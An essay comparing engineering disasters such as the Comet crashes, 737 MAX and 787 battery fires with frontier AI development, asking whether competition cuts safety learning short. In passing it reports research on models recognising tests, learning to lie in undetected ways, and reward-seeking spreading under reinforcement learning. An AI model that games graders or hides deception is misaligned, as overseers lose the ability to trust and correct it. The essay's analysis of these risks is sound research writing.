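# Engineering disasters and frontier AI: where the comparison breaks down

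## How engineering disasters are used as evidence about AI

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often draw on the history of cars and aircraft, because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them) has only a short accident record. They usually conclude that competition makes firms release a product before they have learned to make it safe. Two frequent examples are the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Whether the lesson applies to AI depends on the disanalogies, which are differences between two things that affect whether a conclusion about one holds for the other.

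### The argument in print

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses the Ford Pinto under the heading "Economic Competition Undercuts Safety". In its account, imports took a rising share of American car sales through the 1960s, and Ford responded with a plan to design and build a new model in only 25 months. The car reached customers ahead of schedule, with its fuel tank near the rear bumper. People died in fires, and a jury later held Ford liable. The paper also cites Boeing, which rushed out a more fuel-efficient aircraft to compete with Airbus, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, where the plant's owner had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. It then imagines "similar pressures" on AI companies, where a careful developer works more slowly and loses ground to a careless one, so even firms that want to take care end up rushing.

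Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had already used the 737 MAX for the same purpose in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a paper on the safety of machine learning, the method behind today's AI. They wrote that Boeing developed the aircraft "with unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors". They also argued that strict rules nearly always arrive after a catastrophe, too late to prevent the first disaster, which is why people in aviation say that their regulations "are written in blood".

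Both papers give the disasters a few sentences each, as illustrations, and the Pinto illustration is less well supported than it looks. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, went back to original documents and interviewed people again. They argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was a "routine outcome" of separate units inside the company. If they are right, the familiar picture of executives trading lives for a launch date is wrong. The worry about AI would still apply in a different form, because a company could ship a dangerous model without anyone there having chosen to.

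*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) bases the current version of the argument on failures of this kind. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It means that people gradually come to treat a practice that breaks a safety norm as normal, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers had found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The burden of proof eventually shifted from the people who wanted to launch to the people urging caution, who had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

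Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind the drift. Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle. Managers read past success as proof of safety. Division of labour keeps what one team knows from reaching the people who make decisions ("structural secrecy"). Finally, oversight loses its independence, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US regulator nominally supervised. Barkett and colleagues find all four at AI companies, where each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards at the next, and where the companies define, run and enforce the tests that should restrain them.

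The paper acknowledges that a company that keeps rewriting its safety policy may be drifting or learning, and that the public record fits both readings. To tell these apart, it proposes checking whether the revisions follow competitors' moves or new findings about safety, but it leaves that study to future work. It also grants that an inspector can measure the wear on a seal, whereas an odd answer from an AI model may or may not be a warning.

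Put together from these papers, the argument runs as follows.

1. In car making and aviation, competition has led capable firms to release products before they had learned to make them safe.
2. Frontier AI companies face competition at least as strong.
3. Frontier AI has no better protection against this than the safeguards that failed at Ford and Boeing.
4. So competition will plausibly lead AI companies to release models before they have learned to make them safe.

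The argument depends most on the third premise, which gets the least attention. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues defended a similar premise by comparing AI with nuclear power. They argued that reactors have had accidents even though engineers design them from well-established theory and stress-test the parts, while even the people who build AI models cannot explain their inner workings.

The premises do not include a sudden leap in AI capability. Some older writing on AI risk does depend on one, but Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explicitly does not assume it, and the argument works even if progress is steady. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail, such as a fatigue crack or a model cheating on its task. Suppose a developer needs eighteen months to find and fix one failure mode, and competition leads it to release a stronger model every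 six months. It will release three new models before the first flaw is fixed. These figures are invented, but flaws do sometimes take a long time to discover. Researchers found an unsuspected weakness in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than human players, that let amateurs beat it consistently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that a compressed timeline crowds out safety work that would take years to pay off.

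Early warnings do not necessarily make up for the lost time. Carlsmith writes that "recognizing a problem is distinct from solving it". In his example, developers who penalise a model for the lies they catch may end up with a model that lies only in ways they don't detect.

### Safety learning

According to this argument, competition threatens safety learning, the process by which an industry makes a product safer. The industry has to predict, notice, explain, and correct failures, and hold the product back until it has corrected them.

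A maker of electric kettles might go through all five steps. Its engineers predict that steam will loosen the handle, so they strengthen it. They miss another fault, which the firm notices when customers start returning kettles with melted bases. An engineer cuts the kettles open and finds the explanation, a switch that sticks when limescale builds up. A new switch corrects the fault. Meanwhile, the firm keeps the kettle off the shelves, although a rival's is selling well. Competition can hurry any of these steps, but it puts the most direct pressure on the last, because a firm that holds back its product loses customers to rivals.

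Dennis Gioia, a former recall coordinator at Ford, teaches the Pinto case at Penn State. The university quotes him as saying that before he could act, he had to identify "something that's breaking" and also needed "a pattern of failures". Under that rule, a car has to fail several times on the road before anyone recalls it. Airlines now try to notice trouble earlier. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes a system in which anyone who works in aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the reports for patterns that come before accidents.

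Seven cases, from 1954 to 2026, each bring out one difference between the engineering industries and frontier AI. Each also bears on particular steps.

| Case | Difference | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, 1954 | physical theory | explain |
| Battery fires on the Boeing 787, 2013 | certification | predict |
| UK government test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 2026 | testing | predict, notice |
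| General Motors' faulty ignition switch, recalled in 2014 | liability | notice, correct |
| Breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents, 2026 | accident investigation | explain |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | regulators' powers | hold back |
| Spacecraft deaths of 1967 and AI pauses of 2026 | rivalry | hold back |

### How a frontier model is made and released

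An AI model is made very differently from a kettle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is a network of simple processing units, and when it makes mistakes on the data, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, known as weights. Nobody writes the rules the network follows. In post-training, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then add other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, or tools that let the model plan and act on a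 computer as an "agent". The company can use the model internally, or sell access to it over the internet while continuing to monitor and update it. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

Almost all the testing in this process is behavioural evaluation, in which developers judge a model by what it does on chosen tests, without deriving its behaviour from how it works inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards. It adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Faults are also harder to correct. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a machine-learning system has no separate parts in which an engineer can locate a fault, and that a short patch to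 the code will not remove its errors. The kettle firm could replace a switch, but an AI developer usually has to train the model further and then test it again to see what changed.

### When a difference matters

Most differences between kettles, aircraft and AI models don't show that the comparison fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q or something like it. Here S is car making and aviation, T is frontier AI, and Q is the release of products before their makers have learned to make them safe.

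Some similarities and differences are irrelevant to such an argument, and others have the opposite effect from what one would expect, so counting the similarities and subtracting the differences does not measure its strength. In the encyclopedia's example, biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Present-day Mars is cold like Antarctica, while ancient Mars was warmer and so resembled Antarctica less. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

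The same entry describes the philosopher Paul Bartha's model of analogy, which turns this into a procedure. The first step is to identify what connects the known similarities to the outcome in the source case. The second is to check whether anything in the target case breaks that connection. For Ford and Boeing, the connection is that pressure to ship overcame weak checks and cut learning short. A difference between those cases and frontier AI matters if it affects any part of that sequence.

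Some differences don't affect the argument, such as the fact that cars burn petrol and models run on electricity. Other differences weaken it. A company that serves its model over the internet can change it for every user at once, while a carmaker has to persuade owners to bring their cars in, so correction could be much quicker for AI. Still others strengthen the argument. Carlsmith observes that engineers make bridges and planes reliable partly because they understand the physical principles that govern them. If Boeing went wrong even with that understanding, a company without it is, other things being equal, less likely to get it right. As in the Mars case, the target lacks something that made the outcome less likely in the source.

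The ability to repair AI systems quickly is an advantage, but it can also tempt developers to put off dealing with problems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside quote an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things "that can be fixed later".

### How often, and how bad

The argument's conclusion conflates how often competition cuts safety learning short with how much harm follows when it does, and these two questions need different evidence.

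Famous disasters reveal little about how often failures happen, because writers chose them for being disasters. Barkett and colleagues say their own cases establish "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Estimating the frequency would require counting uneventful launches too, and aviation has had many. Boeing and Airbus are fierce rivals, yet the University of North Dakota puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Will Hunt interviewed experts across the industry for a 2020 report on AI in aviation. According to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which published the report, he found little sign that competitors were undercutting each other on safety, and some sign that they had gradually pushed standards up. Carlsmith cites pharmaceuticals as another industry where firms compete to be first without a collapse in safety, possibly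 because markets, regulation and liability have set a high enough minimum standard of safety. The argument that people will make AI safe as they made aircraft safe draws on the same record. That record comes from industries that already have such a standard, so it supports the argument only to the extent that AI has one too.

Disasters also happen when there is little competition. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this in the 2023 paper, citing Chernobyl and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. They also include Challenger, because the space race had largely faded by 1986, whereas Barkett and colleagues use Challenger as their prime example of production pressure. Both readings can be right, because NASA was under pressure from its own slipping launch schedule, and that kind of pressure can make people rush even without a rival. History therefore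 supports the claim that competition can cut learning short, and it gives good reason to look for the same effect in AI. But it doesn't show how often this happens, or that competition is the only cause of haste.

Severity needs separate treatment because the harm from engineering disasters is limited. Carlsmith notes that the harm from a plane crash is contained and that the industry goes on to build safer planes. He thinks an engineered virus that escapes a laboratory is a closer parallel to a capable AI system that seeks power against its makers' wishes, since both could spread and become harder to stop. In the extreme case, the failure is unrecoverable, meaning the people affected can no longer correct the mistake. No plane crash comes close to this, so crashes cannot show how likely it is. Such a failure would also end safety learning, since every step after prediction requires people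 who are still able to carry it out.

Estimates of AI risk often combine the two questions in one number. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the panel gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. This figure summarizes opinion, and either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion would count as "catastrophic". Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A commercial failure a few times larger would therefore meet the financial threshold while remaining far from unrecoverable.

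## The Comet airliner crashes: finding the cause with known physics

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers when British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, put it into service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the air pressure in its cabin had to be much higher than the pressure outside. The difference was about 8¼ pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than in other aircraft. The cabin swelled slightly on each climb and shrank back on each descent. De Havilland also had to keep the cabin light for the aircraft to be profitable.

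Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Engineers already had the physics that explained the crashes, but the maker, the regulator and the airline all missed the danger. After the crashes, investigators used that physics to find the cause within months, and designers used it to avoid the same problem in later aircraft.

### Back in the air without a cause

On 10 January 1954 a Comet left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, a radio message from its crew broke off after the words "did you get my". The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report of a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cohen, describes what happened next.

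BOAC suspended its Comet flights. A committee of engineers from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which examined British aircraft for certification, listed possible causes: vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wing, a burst window panel and an engine fire. They thought fire the most likely, and saw no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. Engineers then modified the aircraft to guard against everything on the list. The Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, told the minister that nobody had established a definite reason for the accident, but that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory body, the Air Safety Board, also recommended a return to service, and the minister agreed.

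Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, flying from Rome to Cairo, broke up near Naples at about the same height and time after take-off, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped flying Comets at once. The minister then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, which in effect grounded all aircraft of that design.

The industry had tried to correct the failure without first explaining it. It could therefore fix only the causes that somebody had thought of, and it could check the fixes only by flying passengers again.

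### Metal fatigue and the water tank

A piece of metal can break under a load it has already carried thousands of times. Each time the load returns, a tiny crack may grow a little, until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load and the part breaks suddenly. Engineers call this fatigue. How long a part lasts depends mainly on stress, which is the force per unit of area. The higher the stress, the fewer loading cycles the part survives.

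Stress also varies from place to place. When a metal sheet with a hole in it is pulled, the force that would have passed through the missing metal goes around the hole, raising the stress at its edges. This is called a stress concentration. For a small round hole in a wide sheet pulled in one direction, the theory of elasticity gives a peak stress three times that in the rest of the sheet. A sharp corner makes the peak higher. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, contrasts the Comet's squarish windows with the rounded windows of modern airliners, around which stress flows more smoothly.

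After the crash near Naples, the government asked Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate. On 18 April he decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. His staff took a Comet that BOAC had flown, call sign Yoke Uncle, and put its fuselage in a tank. They filled both with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of one flight, released the pressure, and repeated the cycle. If the cabin had been full of air, a rupture would have been like a 500-pound bomb going off. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would be mild and would leave the evidence in place.

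Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test. After the equivalent of another 1,830 in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin split open from the corner of a window. De Havilland repaired it, and Hall's team glued strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the corners of similar windows. They used the readings to estimate that the stress at the edge in normal flight was about 43,000 pounds per square inch, roughly two-thirds of the stress that would break the alloy in a single loading. De Havilland had calculated an average of 28,000 over two or three inches of skin near the corner.

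The aircraft lost off Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples 900. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted that fatigue would have destroyed both so early when the test cabin had lasted 3,060. The explanation was scatter, the engineers' term for variation in fatigue life among supposedly identical structures. Such structures differ in small ways, such as the thickness of the metal or the finish of a rivet hole, and under high stress the strongest may last at least nine times as long as the weakest. Engineers cannot tell from a single test where the specimen falls in that range. If the test cabin happened to be the strongest Comet cabin, the weakest might have failed after about 340 flights. The three known lives differed by a factor of just over three, well within that range. The Press Association's *COMET INQUIRY* reported in November 1954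 that Percy Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, had considered the known failures and thought that the cabins' total flying life would be "very short indeed".

The tank test showed only what could happen to a Comet, so the investigators needed the wreckage to learn what had happened off Elba. They dropped wooden models built to break where they suspected the cabin had failed, and the way the pieces fell matched their interpretation of the debris. They also widened the search of the seabed, and in August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows for radio aerials. The first fracture had started there, probably at a bolt hole near a window corner, where experts found signs of fatigue. Smears of cabin paint on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still attached.

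Tye had told the inquiry that if investigators could confidently rule out every other cause, fatigue would go from possible to most probable. Lord Cohen followed that reasoning and found that fatigue had caused the Elba crash. The same explanation fits the Naples crash, but the wreck lay in about 3,300 feet of water and nobody could examine the metal. According to Hansard (1955), the minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer about that crash.

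By itself, the tank test resembled a behavioural evaluation of an AI model. Engineers loaded a cabin until it broke and counted the cycles. The count became an explanation because a theory connected it to the stress at a particular corner and to marks on the wreckage of a different aircraft that had crashed into the sea.

### Why de Havilland's own tests misled it

De Havilland tested the Comet more severely than the rules required. British rules required a cabin to be designed for twice its working pressure and tested at one and a third times its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested it at twice. The company and the Air Registration Board both believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

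In 1952 and 1953 specialists began to doubt this, and regulators drafted rules for repeated loading. In response, De Havilland pressurised the front section of cabin from its earlier tests about 16,000 more times. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles, including the earlier ones. The company expected a Comet to make 10,000 flights in its working life, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin. The test had correctly shown how and where the cabin would fail, but the number of cycles it took was misleadingly high.

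The section had lasted so long partly because engineers had twice loaded it to double the working pressure in earlier strength tests. If the stress at the window corner was 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight, simple doubling would have made it 86,000, well above the alloy's strength of about 65,000. The corner didn't tear because aluminium alloy can stretch permanently before it breaks, and as the metal at the corner stretched, the metal around it took up more of the load. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back, but the stretched patch could not return to its old size. As a result, the next time the cabin reached normal pressure, the stress at that corner was much lower than in a new cabin.

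The FAA points out that no Comet in service had undergone the same treatment. The strength test had toughened the specimen in the spots where ordinary Comets were weakest, which made it unfit for a fatigue test.

Lord Cohen's technical assessors considered this a partial explanation and noted that it could not be proved directly. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which would have changed the stresses there, and fewer windows than a complete cabin. It was also a single specimen, and if fatigue lives vary ninefold, one cabin may last 18,000 cycles and another from the same production line only 2,000.

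At least one person at the company, chief structural engineer Robert Harper, knew about the main problem. He told the inquiry he had been aware that an overload might prolong the life of the section, but had thought 18,000 cycles left such a large margin that it did not matter. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, his conclusion was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and the accident was not due to anyone's negligence.

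The assessors wrote that people had studied metal fatigue for over a hundred years, and that the principles for designing against it were simple and widely known. But engineers knew fatigue mostly from engines and other machines, whose parts must survive millions of cycles at low stress. Almost nobody designed parts to last only a few thousand cycles at high stress, so this kind of failure was rare and its symptoms unfamiliar. De Havilland also doubted that any calculation could reliably give the peak stress at a window corner, and relied on its tests instead. Hall later made a rough calculation from published solutions for holes in pressurised cylinders, and the result supported his team's measurements.

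So having a theory did not ensure that anyone would apply it in the right place. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues warn that new designs in aviation may hide "unknown unknowns" even from experts. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report a similar problem with aircraft software and systems. They say that no modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to build what they had specified, and that the fatal mistakes came earlier, when people failed to foresee a hazard or wrote the wrong safety requirement.

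The Comet is also not a clear case of competition defeating caution. De Havilland was racing other makers to offer the first pressurised jet service, and that may have made it readier to accept good news. But nobody at the inquiry suggested that the company had wilfully taken unnecessary risks, and it tested beyond what the law required. The company was careful and its physics was sound, but it still lost two aircraft before it understood the design.

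### What the explanation made possible

Once engineers knew why the cabin had failed, they could reproduce the failure in a tank whenever they wanted. They could also make calculations for aircraft that nobody had built yet. In a thin cylinder under pressure, the average stress around the circumference is

stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness of the skin.

An engineer can start from this figure, account for the extra stress around a window, look up how many cycles the alloy survives at that level, and reduce the answer to allow for scatter. Engineers can use the same formula to fix the design. A skin a quarter thicker carries a fifth less stress, and because fatigue life rises steeply as stress falls, its life increases by much more than a fifth. De Havilland proposed thicker skin and redesigned windows for this reason.

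The explanation also changed the rules. The Air Registration Board announced that it would want at least two airframes of each prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. A 1956 British requirement, quoted by the FAA, called for repeated loading of a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". Without an explanation of the misleading test, a regulator would have had no reason to write that clause and might have asked for more cycles on the same spoiled specimen.

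Designers also changed how they thought about cracks. The Comet followed a "safe-life" approach, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. The Boeing 707 and its contemporaries used "fail-safe" structures, in which other parts take over the load if one breaks, and barriers stop a crack from spreading. Regulators later combined the two ideas as "damage tolerance", which requires the structure to stay safe with specified damage until the next inspection.

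The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as the redesigned Comet 4, after its grounding had given rival manufacturers an opportunity. Later fuselages also failed from fatigue, and the FAA describes the Comet crashes as precursors of those accidents. But after 1954 designers could work out where to look for cracks, and roughly when.

### What AI developers have in place of this theory

In some ways, investigating an AI failure is easier than investigating a plane crash. A developer who has kept a model's weights can make exact copies of it and rerun the task as often as needed, while Hall's team had to wait for a fishing boat to recover wreckage. Predicting what a different model will do is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby, who spent their careers on critical systems such as flight controls and describe themselves as outsiders to AI, argue that engineers can show that a system meets its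 specification largely because they understand how it works in every circumstance. Such understanding is seldom possible for behaviour that a system has learned. They conclude that current methods of AI assurance lack adequate theories.

The most established candidate is the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs and use to forecast larger ones. A common form is

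L = E + A ÷ C^α

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the amount of computation used in training, and E, A and α are numbers chosen to fit the data. E is the error that no amount of computation removes. If α were 0.05, for example, using ten times as much computation would cut the rest of the error by about 11%. A developer can thus estimate how good a model will be at prediction before paying to train it.

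A scaling law describes a trend without explaining it, and the error it forecasts is an average over huge amounts of text. It doesn't predict which skills the model will gain or whether the model will cheat on its tasks. De Havilland's stress estimate of 28,000 psi had a similar weakness. It was defensible as an average over a few inches of skin, but the crack started at a single point.

Forecasting is harder still for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Korkmaz (2026) found in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that the method that performs best with little data may not perform best with plenty, and that a line of research had drawn wrong conclusions as a result. However, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics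 for Large Language Models* that a single dominant pattern of change in a model's weights accounts for over 99% of its gains in reasoning. This finding could help developers forecast how well a model will reason, but it doesn't show what else the model learns during training.

#### Reading the neurons

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. For years most of them thought that individual neurons, the simple processing units of a network, mixed too many concepts to be interpreted. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) questioned the need for these additional networks by showing that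 a language model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

The claim became much bolder in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence of tangling and that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) added technical support. It reported that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable. In one open model, keeping only the most active 8% or so of the neurons studied for each piece of text raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

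Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

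These findings give an engineer something like Hall's strain gauges. The engineer can find the neurons behind a finished model's answer, predict what will change when they are switched off, and test the prediction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job.

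It is less clear how far this will carry over to the largest models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore leave researchers more neurons to interpret for every word processed. Another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), praises the Goodfire work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but points out that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to companies' unpublished designs. According to the post, the founders of this research also hoped to anticipate problems in models that do not exist yet.

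Reading neurons does not yet do that, and the Comet inquiry suggests why it may not be enough. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy, told the court that he saw no need to hunt for the "last final speck" that had set off the crack. The general stress around the windows was so high that many spots could have failed. An engineer could use stress to judge a new design without examining every rivet. Researchers can now interpret many individual neurons, but nobody has found an equivalent of stress for neural networks.

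#### Predicting what training will produce

Researchers are now looking for such a quantity in training itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any tendency that a model shows in some of its attempts, such as looking for ways to please the grader. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its more successful attempts, so a trait tends to spread if attempts that show it score higher than those that don't. The framework quantifies such pressures, and van der Weij and colleagues have checked it against several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

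*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical toy model, suggests the same thing. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot. If real training followed a similar curve, a developer could use it much as an aircraft designer uses a fatigue curve, by measuring how common the trait is, choosing how varied to make the training, and predicting whether the trait will dominate. So far the curve has been found only in the toy model. The developer would also have to know which trait to measure, and could miss the important one, just as the engineers who modified the Comet in early 1954 left the fatal flaw off their list of possible faults.

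Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the original result. But no existing theory predicted which of the two models would become a reward-seeker. Until a theory can predict this, a developer that finds the trait, retrains the model and sees it disappear is in much the same position as BOAC in March 1954. The changes may have removed the cause, but the developer can only find out by putting the model back into use or by relying on tests that the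 model may recognise.

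## The Boeing 787 battery fires: what an aircraft certificate rests on

Before an aircraft of a new design may carry passengers, its maker needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own cars. To get a type certificate, the aircraft's maker has to show that dangerous failures will be rare enough, which means predicting failures that nobody has yet seen.

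The Boeing 787 received its type certificate in August 2011. Boeing had estimated that cells in its lithium-ion batteries would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft vented within nine days, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

To get a certificate, an aircraft maker applies to the regulator, which in the US is the FAA. The FAA decides which rules the design has to meet. If the existing rules don't cover a new feature, the FAA writes extra ones, called special conditions. The maker proposes a plan of tests and analyses, the FAA approves it, and the maker carries it out. The FAA then decides whether the results show that the design meets the rules.

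Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards is the central rule for equipment such as batteries and flight controls. The FAA published the latest revision of the rule in the Federal Register (2024), and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to comply. The previous guidance dated from 1988, but for the 787 Boeing used a replacement that a committee had drafted by 2002.

Engineers begin by listing what each system does and working out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They sort the failures by severity, and the more severe a failure is, the rarer it has to be.

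| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Rough limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | may be probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | distress or possible injuries, much more work for the crew | remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

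"Extremely improbable" means nobody expects the failure to happen during the working life of all aircraft of the type. The figure of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That gave an allowance of one in ten million for all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance, or one in a billion.

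To check a design against these limits, engineers often draw a fault tree. They put the dangerous event at the top and work down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. They add the probabilities where any one of several failures would be enough, and multiply them where several have to happen together.

Suppose an aircraft has two pumps and needs only one. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the limit. But if one pump failure in a thousand comes from something that disables both, such as a fire, both will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the limit allows. Engineers may multiply the two probabilities only when the failures are independent, so the FAA tells them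 to search for shared causes, including fluid contamination, loss of power and maintenance mistakes. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

Software needs different treatment because it doesn't wear out. It fails when somebody has made a mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake, so a second identical computer gives no protection. Regulators therefore look at how developers produced it. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At level A, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also show that the tests exercised every condition in every decision in the program. A level describes the care that went into the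 software rather than a measured failure rate.

### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If testers have seen no failures in T hours, they can ask how high the rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

λ ≈ 3 ÷ T.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years. Any failure would lengthen the test, and a significant change to the design would mean starting again.

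Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in a separate paper that year. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who has watched a program run for T hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of lasting another T hours. Butler and Finelli considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the computer take a majority vote. This doesn't solve the problem, because separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so nobody can simply multiply the versions' failure rates to get the combined failure rate.

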